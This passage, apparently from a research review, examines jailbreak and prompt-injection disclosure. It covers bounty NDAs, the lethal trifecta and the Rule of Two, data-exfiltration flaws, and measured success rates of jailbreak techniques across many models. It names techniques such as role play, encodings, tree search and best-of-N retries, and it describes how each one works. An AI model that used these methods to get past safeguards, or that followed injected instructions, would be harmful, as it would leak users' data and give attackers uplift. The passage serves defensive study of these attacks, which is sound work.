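Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that, in practice, the bounty NDAs protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, but they grade the jailbreaks themselves and can forbid the finders to disagree in public. A company might also prefer not to acknowledge a report at all, because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as a possible reason for silences like xAI's, but they have no direct evidence, and an understaffed safety team would explain them equally well.

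They also point out that Anthropic has an open channel for jailbreaks related to hacking and a closed one for those related to biology. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the open channel followed the government's action against Fable 5. The timing fits, but Carlini's rule also gives a safety reason to treat biology more strictly, since the people at risk can do little to protect themselves.

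This is a good reason to withhold prompts, perhaps even after a fix, since a close variant may still work. It is a much weaker reason to stop participants from saying that they found a jailbreak, how serious it was and how long the company took to respond. An attacker would learn little from those facts, but customers and governments could use them to compare developers. The clearing house's proposed statistics would give the same information without naming individual techniques.

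The industry has begun to agree on how to grade some jailbreaks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum has released the first version of a shared severity framework. The framework covers attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, but not the biological jailbreaks for which OpenAI and Anthropic impose their strictest NDAs.

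## The case for treating the weakness as permanent and limiting the damage

A third view is that it matters much less who knows about an attack than either supporters or opponents of publishing attacks believe. Each attack is a symptom of the missing boundary between instructions and data, so blocking one leaves countless others, and hiding one only keeps it from people who could find another. Supporters of this view want developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to build products in which a successful attack can do little damage.

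### The comparison with SQL injection

In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns that prompt injection could repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected themselves. Developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of break-ins and leaks, and the attack is now rare on websites. If companies add language models to most of their software without planning for prompt injection, a similar wave of breaches may follow. There is also a good chance that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, will never have a complete fix.

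David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model will always be open to confusion. Its developers should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If they can't tolerate the risk that remains after precautions, the task may not suit a language model.

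In an exchange on X, Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at a simple rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company wouldn't let a stranger who writes to its sales address export the customer database, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Ordinary software has to enforce this limit, because it will do so whatever the model outputs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may get an agent into a system but doesn't settle which actions the agent may take there. David C recommends logging tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones can give early warning.

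The NCSC still gives similar advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency urged companies to use sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment), human oversight and tight access controls. OpenAI also expects the problem to last. Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* reports that the company compares prompt injection to scams, which people can reduce but never eliminate.

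It is not clear that the predicted wave of breaches has arrived. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP's 2025 report on agent security listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists recorded flaws, vendors' warnings and breaches. But SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article from August 2026, still describes the best-known examples of injection as mostly research demonstrations.

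### The lethal trifecta and the rule of two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" applies this thinking to data theft. An attacker needs untrusted content to carry the injection, private data to steal and a way to send that data out. A developer who completely removes any one of these three prevents the theft, however persuasive the injected text is.

Willison doesn't accept filters as a substitute for limiting the damage. Vendors often claim their filters catch about 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

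Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as by deleting a file or making a payment. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed this addition because his trifecta covers only theft, and some injections do worse. He thought the rule was the best practical advice available.

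Meta allows an agent that needs all three properties to have them if a person, or some other reliable check, approves its actions. An agent can also change properties partway through a session. For example, it might research a question on the web with no access to company systems, then permanently lose its outside connection before it gains that access.

### An email assistant with one ability removed

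Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's private mail, processes messages from strangers and can send email. A spam message tells it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. With all three abilities, the assistant can do it. The developer has three ways to prevent this, each with a cost:

| Ability removed | What an injection could still do | What the user loses |
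|---|---|---|
| Seeing untrusted messages: the assistant handles mail only from approved senders | Steal the mailbox, if a criminal takes over an approved sender's account or an approved sender forwards the attacker's text | Help with mail from new customers, job applicants and other strangers |
| Reading private mail: the assistant sees only the message it is answering | Send rude, false or fraudulent replies in the user's name | Replies that draw on earlier correspondence, and searches of the inbox |
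| Sending data out: the assistant only writes summaries and drafts | Put a lie in a summary, such as new bank details for a supplier | Automatic replies, since the user has to check and send each one |

Most people would probably lose the least by choosing the last option, and Willison also considers the way out the easiest of the three to restrict. But the developer has to remove more than the assistant's ability to send mail. If the assistant can still delete mail, an injection could make it delete a bank's fraud warning. The trifecta doesn't cover this, but the rule of two does, because deleting mail changes state.

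In a June 2026 talk, Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security, called both rules "helpful heuristics for reducing blast radius" (the damage that one successful attack can do) but not complete defences, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). He also said researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. In the email assistant, for example, the false bank details require only untrusted messages and private mail, and the fraudulent replies require only untrusted messages and the ability to send.

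Meta intends its rule to prevent only the most serious results of an injection, and it classes misinformation in an agent's reply as less serious. But a company that pays a false invoice because of such a reply could lose more than it would from a leaked mailbox.

### Overlooked ways out

An agent can leak data through anything that contacts an outside server, so developers may leave such a channel open without realising. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, reported in May 2026. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and the email could include an image stored on an attacker's server. When the user opened the email, the request for the image could carry data to the attacker.

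Anthropic restricted Claude's web tool more carefully, letting it open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul exploited the links by building a site where each one stood for a letter, so that Claude spelled out information through the links it followed. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

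The controls can also help an attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel said some attacks were easier because the commands they needed were already on an approved list. In others, he said, the agent's own output had changed the limits of its sandbox. He recommended short-lived credentials, along with monitoring that can detect and stop an attack as quickly as an agent acts.

Developers can remove these flaws completely, unlike a model's general tendency to follow injected text. Once Claude's tool can't follow the links, an attacker can't bring that leak back by rewording the page. In June 2025, Willison listed more than a dozen products in which he had seen this kind of data theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the cases he knew of, usually by blocking the route through which the data left.

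Disclosure therefore matters more than one would expect from viewing attacks as symptoms. Although the injected text in each case was one of countless variants, the route out of the system was a specific flaw that somebody had to find and report. An embargo also works well for such flaws, because it lasts only until the developer has fixed them.

### Agents that need all three abilities

The abilities people most want from an agent are the ones that make it dangerous. Companies that restrict agents too heavily can see their trials fail, according to SC Media. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, offers a way to keep agents more useful. The model only proposes actions, and ordinary software outside the model carries them out only if fixed rules allow it. As of August 2026, no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL.

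In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests to make it harder for an injection to send data to an attacker. An injection can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the setting wasn't meant for everyone because it makes ChatGPT less useful, but he recommended it to people at higher risk. Willison liked the design but inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against an attacker determined to steal data.

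Meta's other answer, human approval, looks weak in practice. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual permission requests, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions automatically, would have blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default on most plans, but Willison also thinks people stop paying attention when they have to click "OK" every few steps.

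An automatic check isn't yet a reliable replacement. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and none of its 720 injection attempts succeeded. On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that did. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports a claimed success rate of 80%. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) gives the counts. The main version succeeded in three of five runs, and two forms of another version succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warns that these samples are too small to give a general rate. They do show that auto mode could withstand all 720 attempts in one test and still be vulnerable to a new attack.

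Before Rehberger's attack appeared, Willison had asked for more independent evidence. He planned to keep looking for productive ways to run agents without giving them data or tools that could cause harm.

### Jailbreaks and Google's position

Limits on tools hardly help against a jailbreak when the harm is the answer itself. A developer could take away all of a chatbot's tools, and a jailbreak could still draw out instructions for a weapon. Meta lists "attacker uplift", or help that makes an attacker more capable, among the threats its rule isn't enough to prevent. A developer has to limit this kind of damage by restricting who can use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or what the model can do, as with Fable 5.

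In *Jailbreaking*, a post for the security company Blue41, Van hamme defends companies' apparent indifference to single jailbreaks. Van hamme argues that attackers can download open models with the safety training already removed, and that a jailbroken model gives them little they couldn't find elsewhere. Van hamme expected this to change as models improved, and it probably has for the strongest models, such as Mythos Preview.

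Google's reward programmes have treated jailbreaks and injections differently from the start. The rules that Google (2023) set covered injections that secretly change a victim's account, but not jailbreaks in a user's own session. A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out:

- They usually affect only the session of the person using them, so their impact is hard to assess.
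- It is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak, and Google pays only the first person to report a flaw.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and preventing them all may be infeasible.

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. The programme still doesn't cover jailbreaks and prompt injections in themselves, but Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google therefore pays for an attack's effect on a victim, whatever text the attacker used. It doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

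The stronger reason for Google not to pay for jailbreaks is that they usually don't harm users of the product, though a jailbreak about weapons could endanger other people. The possibly infinite number of jailbreaks can't be the deciding reason, because an attacker can also word an injection in countless ways, and Google still pays for injections that harm a user.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some fixes are quick. This could be true of a particular class of jailbreaks even if Google is right about the underlying weakness. But a developer needs examples before it can start on even a partial fix, which is a reason to accept reports.

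## Whether attacks stop working once they are public

If companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say, published attacks should gradually stop working. To test this properly, researchers would have to run the same attack on every later version of a model, alongside a similar attack that had stayed secret. Otherwise, a fall in the success rate could come from general improvements in safety training rather than from publication. Researchers have mostly run only parts of this test. Their results suggest that the exact text of an attack stops working much sooner than the technique behind it, and that both last longer on some companies' models than on others.

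### Forum prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

During 2023 OpenAI kept older versions of GPT-3.5 available, so outsiders could see what each update had changed. Takemoto's *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) paired each of the 390 prohibited questions from Shen and colleagues' forum study with 24 of the forum prompts and tested them on the March, June and November versions. A question counted as a success if GPT-3.5 judged that at least one of its 24 prompts had got a direct answer. The success rate fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November.

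Even the 51.3% figure overstates how well the old prompts worked, because the November version answered 34.4% of the questions with no jailbreak at all when each was asked up to 25 times. With the forum prompts, it answered every question asking for a legal opinion, but only 10% of those about illegal activity and 6.7% of those about fraud. On a separate set of 50 plainly harmful requests, the forum prompts succeeded 8% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 2% on GPT-4, but 58% on Google's Gemini-Pro.

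Takemoto also tried an attack with no fixed text, in which the model rewords a question in milder terms and then answers the new wording. This worked for more than 80% of the questions on each of the three versions. The updates had therefore weakened the known prompts without making GPT-3.5 much harder to jailbreak in other ways, as one would expect if OpenAI was reacting to the prompts in circulation.

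The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI. The rewording attack could be repeated until it produced a prompt that worked on the version being tested, while the forum prompts were fixed. The model's softer wording can also remove a question's harmful meaning, and GPT-3.5 may not have detected when that happened. But Shen and colleagues' tests of reworded prompts after the November update support the same conclusion.

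### DAN and role play in finished products

Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* covers 17 AI websites as of November 2024. The testers had access only to the public web pages, so they did everything by hand. For each technique, they used five prompts per goal, sent each prompt five times, and read the answers to decide whether the attack had succeeded.

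Prompts asking the model to play the character DAN worked on 7.5% to 9.2% of attempts, depending on the kind of harmful content. Other role-play prompts worked on 48.5% to 69.9%, and prompts that hid the request in a story worked on 52.1% to 73.9%. Developers had apparently trained their models to resist DAN, but other characters still often worked.

Unit 42 did not test earlier versions of the same products, so its figures can't show how much DAN's success rate had fallen. But the testers tried both kinds of prompt on the same products at about the same time, so the gap between them is hard to explain unless developers had targeted DAN specifically.

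A second well-known attack, asking a model to repeat one word or letter endlessly, had almost stopped working. This method extracted ChatGPT's training data in 2023, but it now leaked data in only 2.4% of attempts. All the leaks came from one product, which began printing text from a maths website after several thousand repetitions. Here developers had mostly blocked the technique and not just one wording of it, perhaps because a request to repeat something thousands of times is easy to recognise and has few innocent uses. The exception matters to anyone buying a product built on an older or private model, which may lack a fix that the large companies made long ago.

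Unit 42 kept the 17 products anonymous, so nobody else can check which of them have improved. In May 2026, Cisco published tests of 15 named closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the testers sent about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-message attacks. The longer attacks used familiar techniques such as role play, splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces, and gradual escalation.

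Cisco reports that these longer attacks succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate when its reasoning mode was off, and turning that mode on cut the rate by 44.83 percentage points. The rates for Claude models were between 11% and 16%. The testers changed their approach after each refusal, so these results are evidence that the techniques still work but provide little evidence about whether old attack texts do.

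### Published methods that were weaker than reported

An attack can also seem to weaken because it never worked as well as its inventors thought. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) retested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. It applied each method to 60 harmful questions and counted an attempt as a success only if the model understood the harmful request and answered it completely.

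Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly among models from the same family. But some small models resisted better than large ones because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions and produced confused answers.

The trend probably makes newer models look somewhat safer than they are. Several of the methods use a model to develop the attack text, and Huang and colleagues used Llama 2-7B or GPT-4o-mini for this wherever they could. The newest targets therefore faced texts developed on older or smaller models. An attacker who ran the same methods directly against a new model might do better.

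Some methods also scored far below their original reports. Huang and colleagues attribute this to methods that restate a question, break it up or rewrite it repeatedly, which can change its original meaning. The model then gives a harmless answer, which a lenient judge counts as a jailbreak.

To measure how often judges make this mistake, the researchers collected 330 answers that GPT-4o-mini gave to these attacks, leaving out any with a stock apology, and had people label them. The published accuracy figures imply that 73 of the 330, or 22%, fully answered the harmful question. The judge from one existing benchmark, JailbreakRadar, identified nearly all of these, but about three-quarters of the answers it marked as successes were not successes. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues aimed at "empty jailbreaks", checks whether an answer refuses, how specific it is and how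 convincing it is. In this test it missed about three-quarters of the real successes.

If one paper reports that an attack works 90% of the time and a later paper reports 20%, the drop may come from a stricter judge rather than a fix by the developer. This is a reason to trust studies that run the same test on several models, such as Takemoto's and JailMeter, more than comparisons between figures from different papers.

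### Fixed templates and adaptive attacks on Claude

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested static and adaptive attacks on the same recent models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The first version, from June 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a response as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified it as harmful.

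The static attacks were six fixed templates, including text encodings, DAN-style role play and requests disguised as encyclopedia articles. In the persuasion attack, an AI model rewrites each request only once, for example by appealing to authority. In tree search, the attacking model writes several versions, drops the weak ones and revises the promising ones based on the target's replies. Researchers had already published all of these methods.

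| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The templates had almost stopped working, with 97 successes in nearly 94,000 attempts on the first two models. Tree search is just as public, but it writes a new text for each request, so developers can't block those texts in advance. Most of its successes took only one or two steps.

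Published methods for writing new attacks have also become less effective, though. Takemoto used one of them, called PAIR, to jailbreak GPT-4 on 84.6% of the forum study's questions. In Franco's partial run against Opus 4.8, it succeeded in 7.66% of attempts. The two studies used different questions and Franco's judging was much stricter, which explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

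Fable 5.1 did worse than the model it replaced, mainly because persuasion worked on it much more often. Franco used a newer attacking model for that round, so the size of the change is uncertain. Even so, a developer can't assume that an attack that failed on one version will fail on the next.

Fable 5's advantage came partly from not replying. It returned an empty response to 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When it did reply, tree search succeeded 9.74% of the time, almost the same as the 10.13% for Opus 4.8. An attack that gets no reply has still failed, so the protection is real, but the similar success rates suggest that the underlying model was not much more resistant to tree search.

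### 0DIN's shrinking count

Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall reports that 130 entries worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 test was short because Anthropic withdrew the model three days after its release, and Hall expected the count to rise once testers regained access.

Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or define "worked". 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, a continuously updated list, at one point covered 26 models and 1,697 different attacks. If the catalogue held about that many attacks in June, roughly 8% of them worked on Opus 4.7, 5% on Opus 4.8 and less than 1% on Fable 5.

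0DIN's researchers check each attack before adding it, so every entry presumably worked on some model at some time. Yet the average success rate across the 26 models was only 7.2%. Some attacks have stopped working since their discovery, and others only ever worked on the model they were designed for, but the ranking doesn't show how much each effect contributes to the low average.

The fall on Claude is also weak evidence about the effect of publication. 0DIN keeps its catalogue private, so Anthropic couldn't have copied the entries from a website and blocked them. Anthropic may have received some entries as reports or found the same texts elsewhere, but general hardening, including the classifiers on Fable 5, would explain the fall at least as well.

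A model that resists one list of known attacks may not resist another. Cisco's single-prompt attacks worked on GPT-5.4 only 2.74% of the time, while 36% of the attacks that 0DIN tried on it succeeded. The two organisations may define success differently, and 0DIN's attacks were found by hand and had already passed a check. A developer who saw only Cisco's single-prompt result could easily have concluded that known attacks no longer worked on GPT-5.4.

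### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute measures progress by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a method that consistently gets accurate, harmful help over many exchanges. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a December talk, compares two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the first in about ten minutes using a known public attack. The second took more than seven hours.

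The team would presumably have finished much sooner if the public attack had still worked on the second model, so the comparison suggests that a ready-made attack stopped being enough within six months. But Xander Davies did not name the models, and they may come from different companies, in which case the difference wouldn't show that anyone had fixed anything between the two tests. Davies calls the measure rough. The testers had also been improving their methods, so the second model may be even harder to break than the times suggest.

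In Davies's second comparison, which involves a single model, breaking the safeguards on biological weapons took about five hours, while breaking those on other harmful subjects took about ten minutes. He attributes the difference to developers' investment in protections, such as separate classifiers and extra training, for a few dangerous subjects. Smarter models aren't automatically safer, since in a competition the institute ran with the testing company Gray Swan, models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

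An old jailbreak can therefore fail on one subject and still work on another with the same model. This may be why people can post screenshots of a jailbroken model on the day a developer announces strong test results. As of the talk, the institute had jailbroken every model it had tried.

### A Reddit method seven months later

Developers can only fix a public attack if they notice it and decide to act. *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, May 2025) reported that a jailbreak method still worked on many leading models more than seven months after someone posted it on Reddit. The researchers then built a broader version that got past the safeguards of nearly every model they tried.

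They reported this to several large developers, both directly and through bug bounties. Some never replied. Others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes, and most of those programmes' rules do exclude them.

Fire and colleagues do not name the models or give success rates, so their result is hard to assess. "Many" could mean four models out of seven or 20 out of 25, and a method that works once in 50 tries is a much smaller problem than one that works every time. The study does show that not every developer had blocked the method seven months after it became public. This is consistent with the product tests from six months earlier, in which storytelling and role play still worked more than half the time on most goals.

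### FAR.AI's three-stage test

FAR.AI's tests from the summer of 2026 give the most detailed picture of how public techniques perform on leading models. Timm and colleagues used 67 building blocks, most of them public. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as asking the model to fill in the missing chapter of an invented technical manual. Another 21 are additions, such as giving the model a character to play. The rest are 17 ways of disguising text, such as a cipher, and six standard follow-up messages.

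Each attack combined one core strategy with some of the others. A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. Trying all 1,500 on every harmful request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages, separately for each model and each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

| Stage | Harmful requests per subject | Success rate needed |
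|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

An attack that passed all three stages counted as a universal jailbreak for that subject. The first stage required at least four successes out of eight, so the team was unlikely to discard a good attack by chance. If all requests are equally difficult, an attack that works on three-quarters of them has about a 97% chance of passing this stage, while one that works on a fifth has about a 6% chance.

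The team tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29, and Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13. These were the main results:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

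77% of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the expert had not designed them for either model or for any one subject. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that someone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about 15 minutes with an ordinary web search. The techniques still worked on these two models despite being public.

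FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or for their newer counterparts in the table. The launch post estimates that an attacker using the same random search would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. If so, how long a public technique keeps working would depend mostly on how much work each developer puts into defending against it.

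The two Grok versions support this. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, which suggests that SpaceXAI improved its biology protections between the two releases. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

The test's automated judge missed nearly a quarter of real jailbreaks. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely enough to pass. The misses were probably more common among borderline answers, but the counts for Grok and Gemini are still more likely to be too low than too high. The test also used only static attacks. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because of their cost, though it notes that they can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. Franco's tree search did get harmful answers from Fable 5, but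 only on about 5% of requests and across a much wider range of subjects.

FAR.AI rewrote the public prompts it used, assuming that developers had blocked the originals, but it didn't test whether they had. Takemoto's results and the low success of DAN in Unit 42's tests make the assumption reasonable. To confirm it, FAR.AI would have had to run the originals alongside the rewritten prompts, which would have shown how much of an attack's success on Grok depended on the new wording.

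### Why 0DIN counted 91 and FAR.AI none

0DIN and FAR.AI both tested Opus 4.8 in mid-2026. One found 91 working jailbreaks and the other found no universal ones, most likely because they were counting different things.

Hall doesn't define "worked", so a single harmful answer may have been enough. FAR.AI required an attack to succeed on about 54 of 72 requests in one subject. If a jailbreak got Opus 4.8 to answer one harmful request in eight, 0DIN could count it, but FAR.AI would usually drop it after the first stage. All 91 of 0DIN's jailbreaks could be like this without contradicting FAR.AI's result.

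The tests probably covered different subjects too. FAR.AI asked only about weapons and hacking, where developers have concentrated their protection. 0DIN pays for reports on a broader range of problems, and if its tests included milder subjects, attacks would have succeeded more easily. The UK institute's times of ten minutes and five hours show the same kind of difference. The attacks also differed. FAR.AI built its own from mostly public parts, while some of 0DIN's may never have been public, which would have given Anthropic less chance to block them.

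Franco's results for the same model show how both counts can be right. The four families of attack drew 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8, but each succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts. Someone who wants one embarrassing screenshot can choose from many known attacks, but none of the public techniques FAR.AI tested on this model worked reliably enough to help someone through every step of making a weapon.

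### Newer models and prompt injection

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests. FAR.AI planned to update its leaderboard with each major release. Gray Swan launched another public comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on December 1, 2026, covering both indirect prompt injection and misuse (Gray Swan, 2026). The company also does private testing for AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and publishes the underlying results.

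iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that within 15 attacks, hidden instructions took over Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. Anthropic's models were close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from NVIDIA.

Gray Swan develops its tests partly from challenges in which more than 23,000 people try to break models, so some of the attacks may have been new, and the results can't show whether old injections have stopped working. Based on these results, though, a company that moves its email assistant from Gemini to an open model should retest it, even against injections that had failed for months.

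## Why a known technique survives attempts to fix it

Developers have trained their models against jailbreaks for years, yet role play, storytelling and disguised text still work on some products. Safety training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, and it covers fewer kinds of text than a model can interpret. Developers could block a technique more broadly, but they would usually block harmless requests too. Even a good fix may not reach every product, and agents keep adding new places where attackers can put their text.

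### Small chances and many tries

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. The same request can therefore get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Safety training makes refusal more likely but often leaves some chance of an answer, as Nguyen and colleagues showed by sending repeated requests to Llama 2-7B.

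Suppose a request succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries don't affect one another. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The attacker needs only one success, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries | 3,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
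| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

If extra safety training cuts an attack's chance of success per try from 1% to 0.1%, someone who tries 300 times has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 95%. But the attacker can get back to 95% by trying 3,000 times, which is easy for a script if nobody stops it. The training is therefore much more useful to a developer who also detects and bans accounts that keep trying.

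The formula goes wrong when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a 2% chance of success per try and the other half can never succeed. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts success on 95% of requests after 300 tries, but the true figure is 50%. Attackers who learn from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, because their chance of success rises over repeated tries.

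*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) measured the effect of repeated tries on real models by sending them many altered copies of each harmful request. The success rate kept rising with the number of tries, N, and roughly followed a power law, −log(success rate) = aN^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The constant b, which sets how fast the left side falls toward zero as the success rate approaches 100%, was similar for many of the models. The fit was good enough to forecast an attack's success rate from a tenth of the tries.

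The simple formula predicts that the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially with repeated attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested this with 10,000 altered copies of each request, counting how many worked. Across a large and varied set of requests, the share that had not yet succeeded followed a power law, which falls much more slowly, probably because the easy requests succeeded early and only the hard ones remained. In any finite set, though, the hardest request eventually accounts for most of the remaining chance of failure, which from then on shrinks exponentially. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to repeated attempts at one request, but a poor guide to the average over a mixed set.

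The results also depend on how researchers collect the data. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), a statistical study of these curves, points out that the Best-of-N team stopped testing a request at its first success or after 10,000 tries. A request that succeeded on the first try therefore tells us very little about its true chance of success per try. Thousands of tries also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a jailbreak. If it does so once in every 1,000 harmless answers, the chance of a false success within 300 tries is 26%, as the table's second row shows.

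### What safety training leaves out

The names of NIST's two families of jailbreak, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which tries to explain why safety training fails. A chatbot's developer trains it to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict.

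One attack asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the opening. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so the model's training in predicting text then makes an answer more likely. To test this explanation, the researchers changed the opening to "Hello!", and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another attack told the model to avoid the usual words of a refusal. When the researchers reversed those rules to encourage apologies, the attack no longer worked on any request in the set.

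Mismatched generalisation happens because safety training uses much less varied text than general training. Large models learn to read Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, during general training, but safety training probably includes few or no harmful requests in that form. Developers can add some, but Wei and colleagues list many other disguises, including Morse code, Pig Latin, synonyms for sensitive words and words split into pieces. Models can often follow a disguised request even when their safety training doesn't carry over to it.

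The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in 2023. They used 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own safety tests, and 317 others that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' tests. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, so a stricter judge would probably have given a lower figure. Developers replaced these models long ago, but the explanation still helps predict which fixes will be incomplete.

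More safety examples reduce the mismatch, but it may return when a model learns to process a new kind of text. Wei and colleagues therefore don't expect larger models to solve the problem. They argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a simple filter that can't decode a cipher will pass an encoded message that the model can decode.

Gaps in safety training may not be the whole explanation. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models. They measured how similar each pair of models was by checking whether the same harmless prompts were close neighbours in both models' internal activations. The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other.

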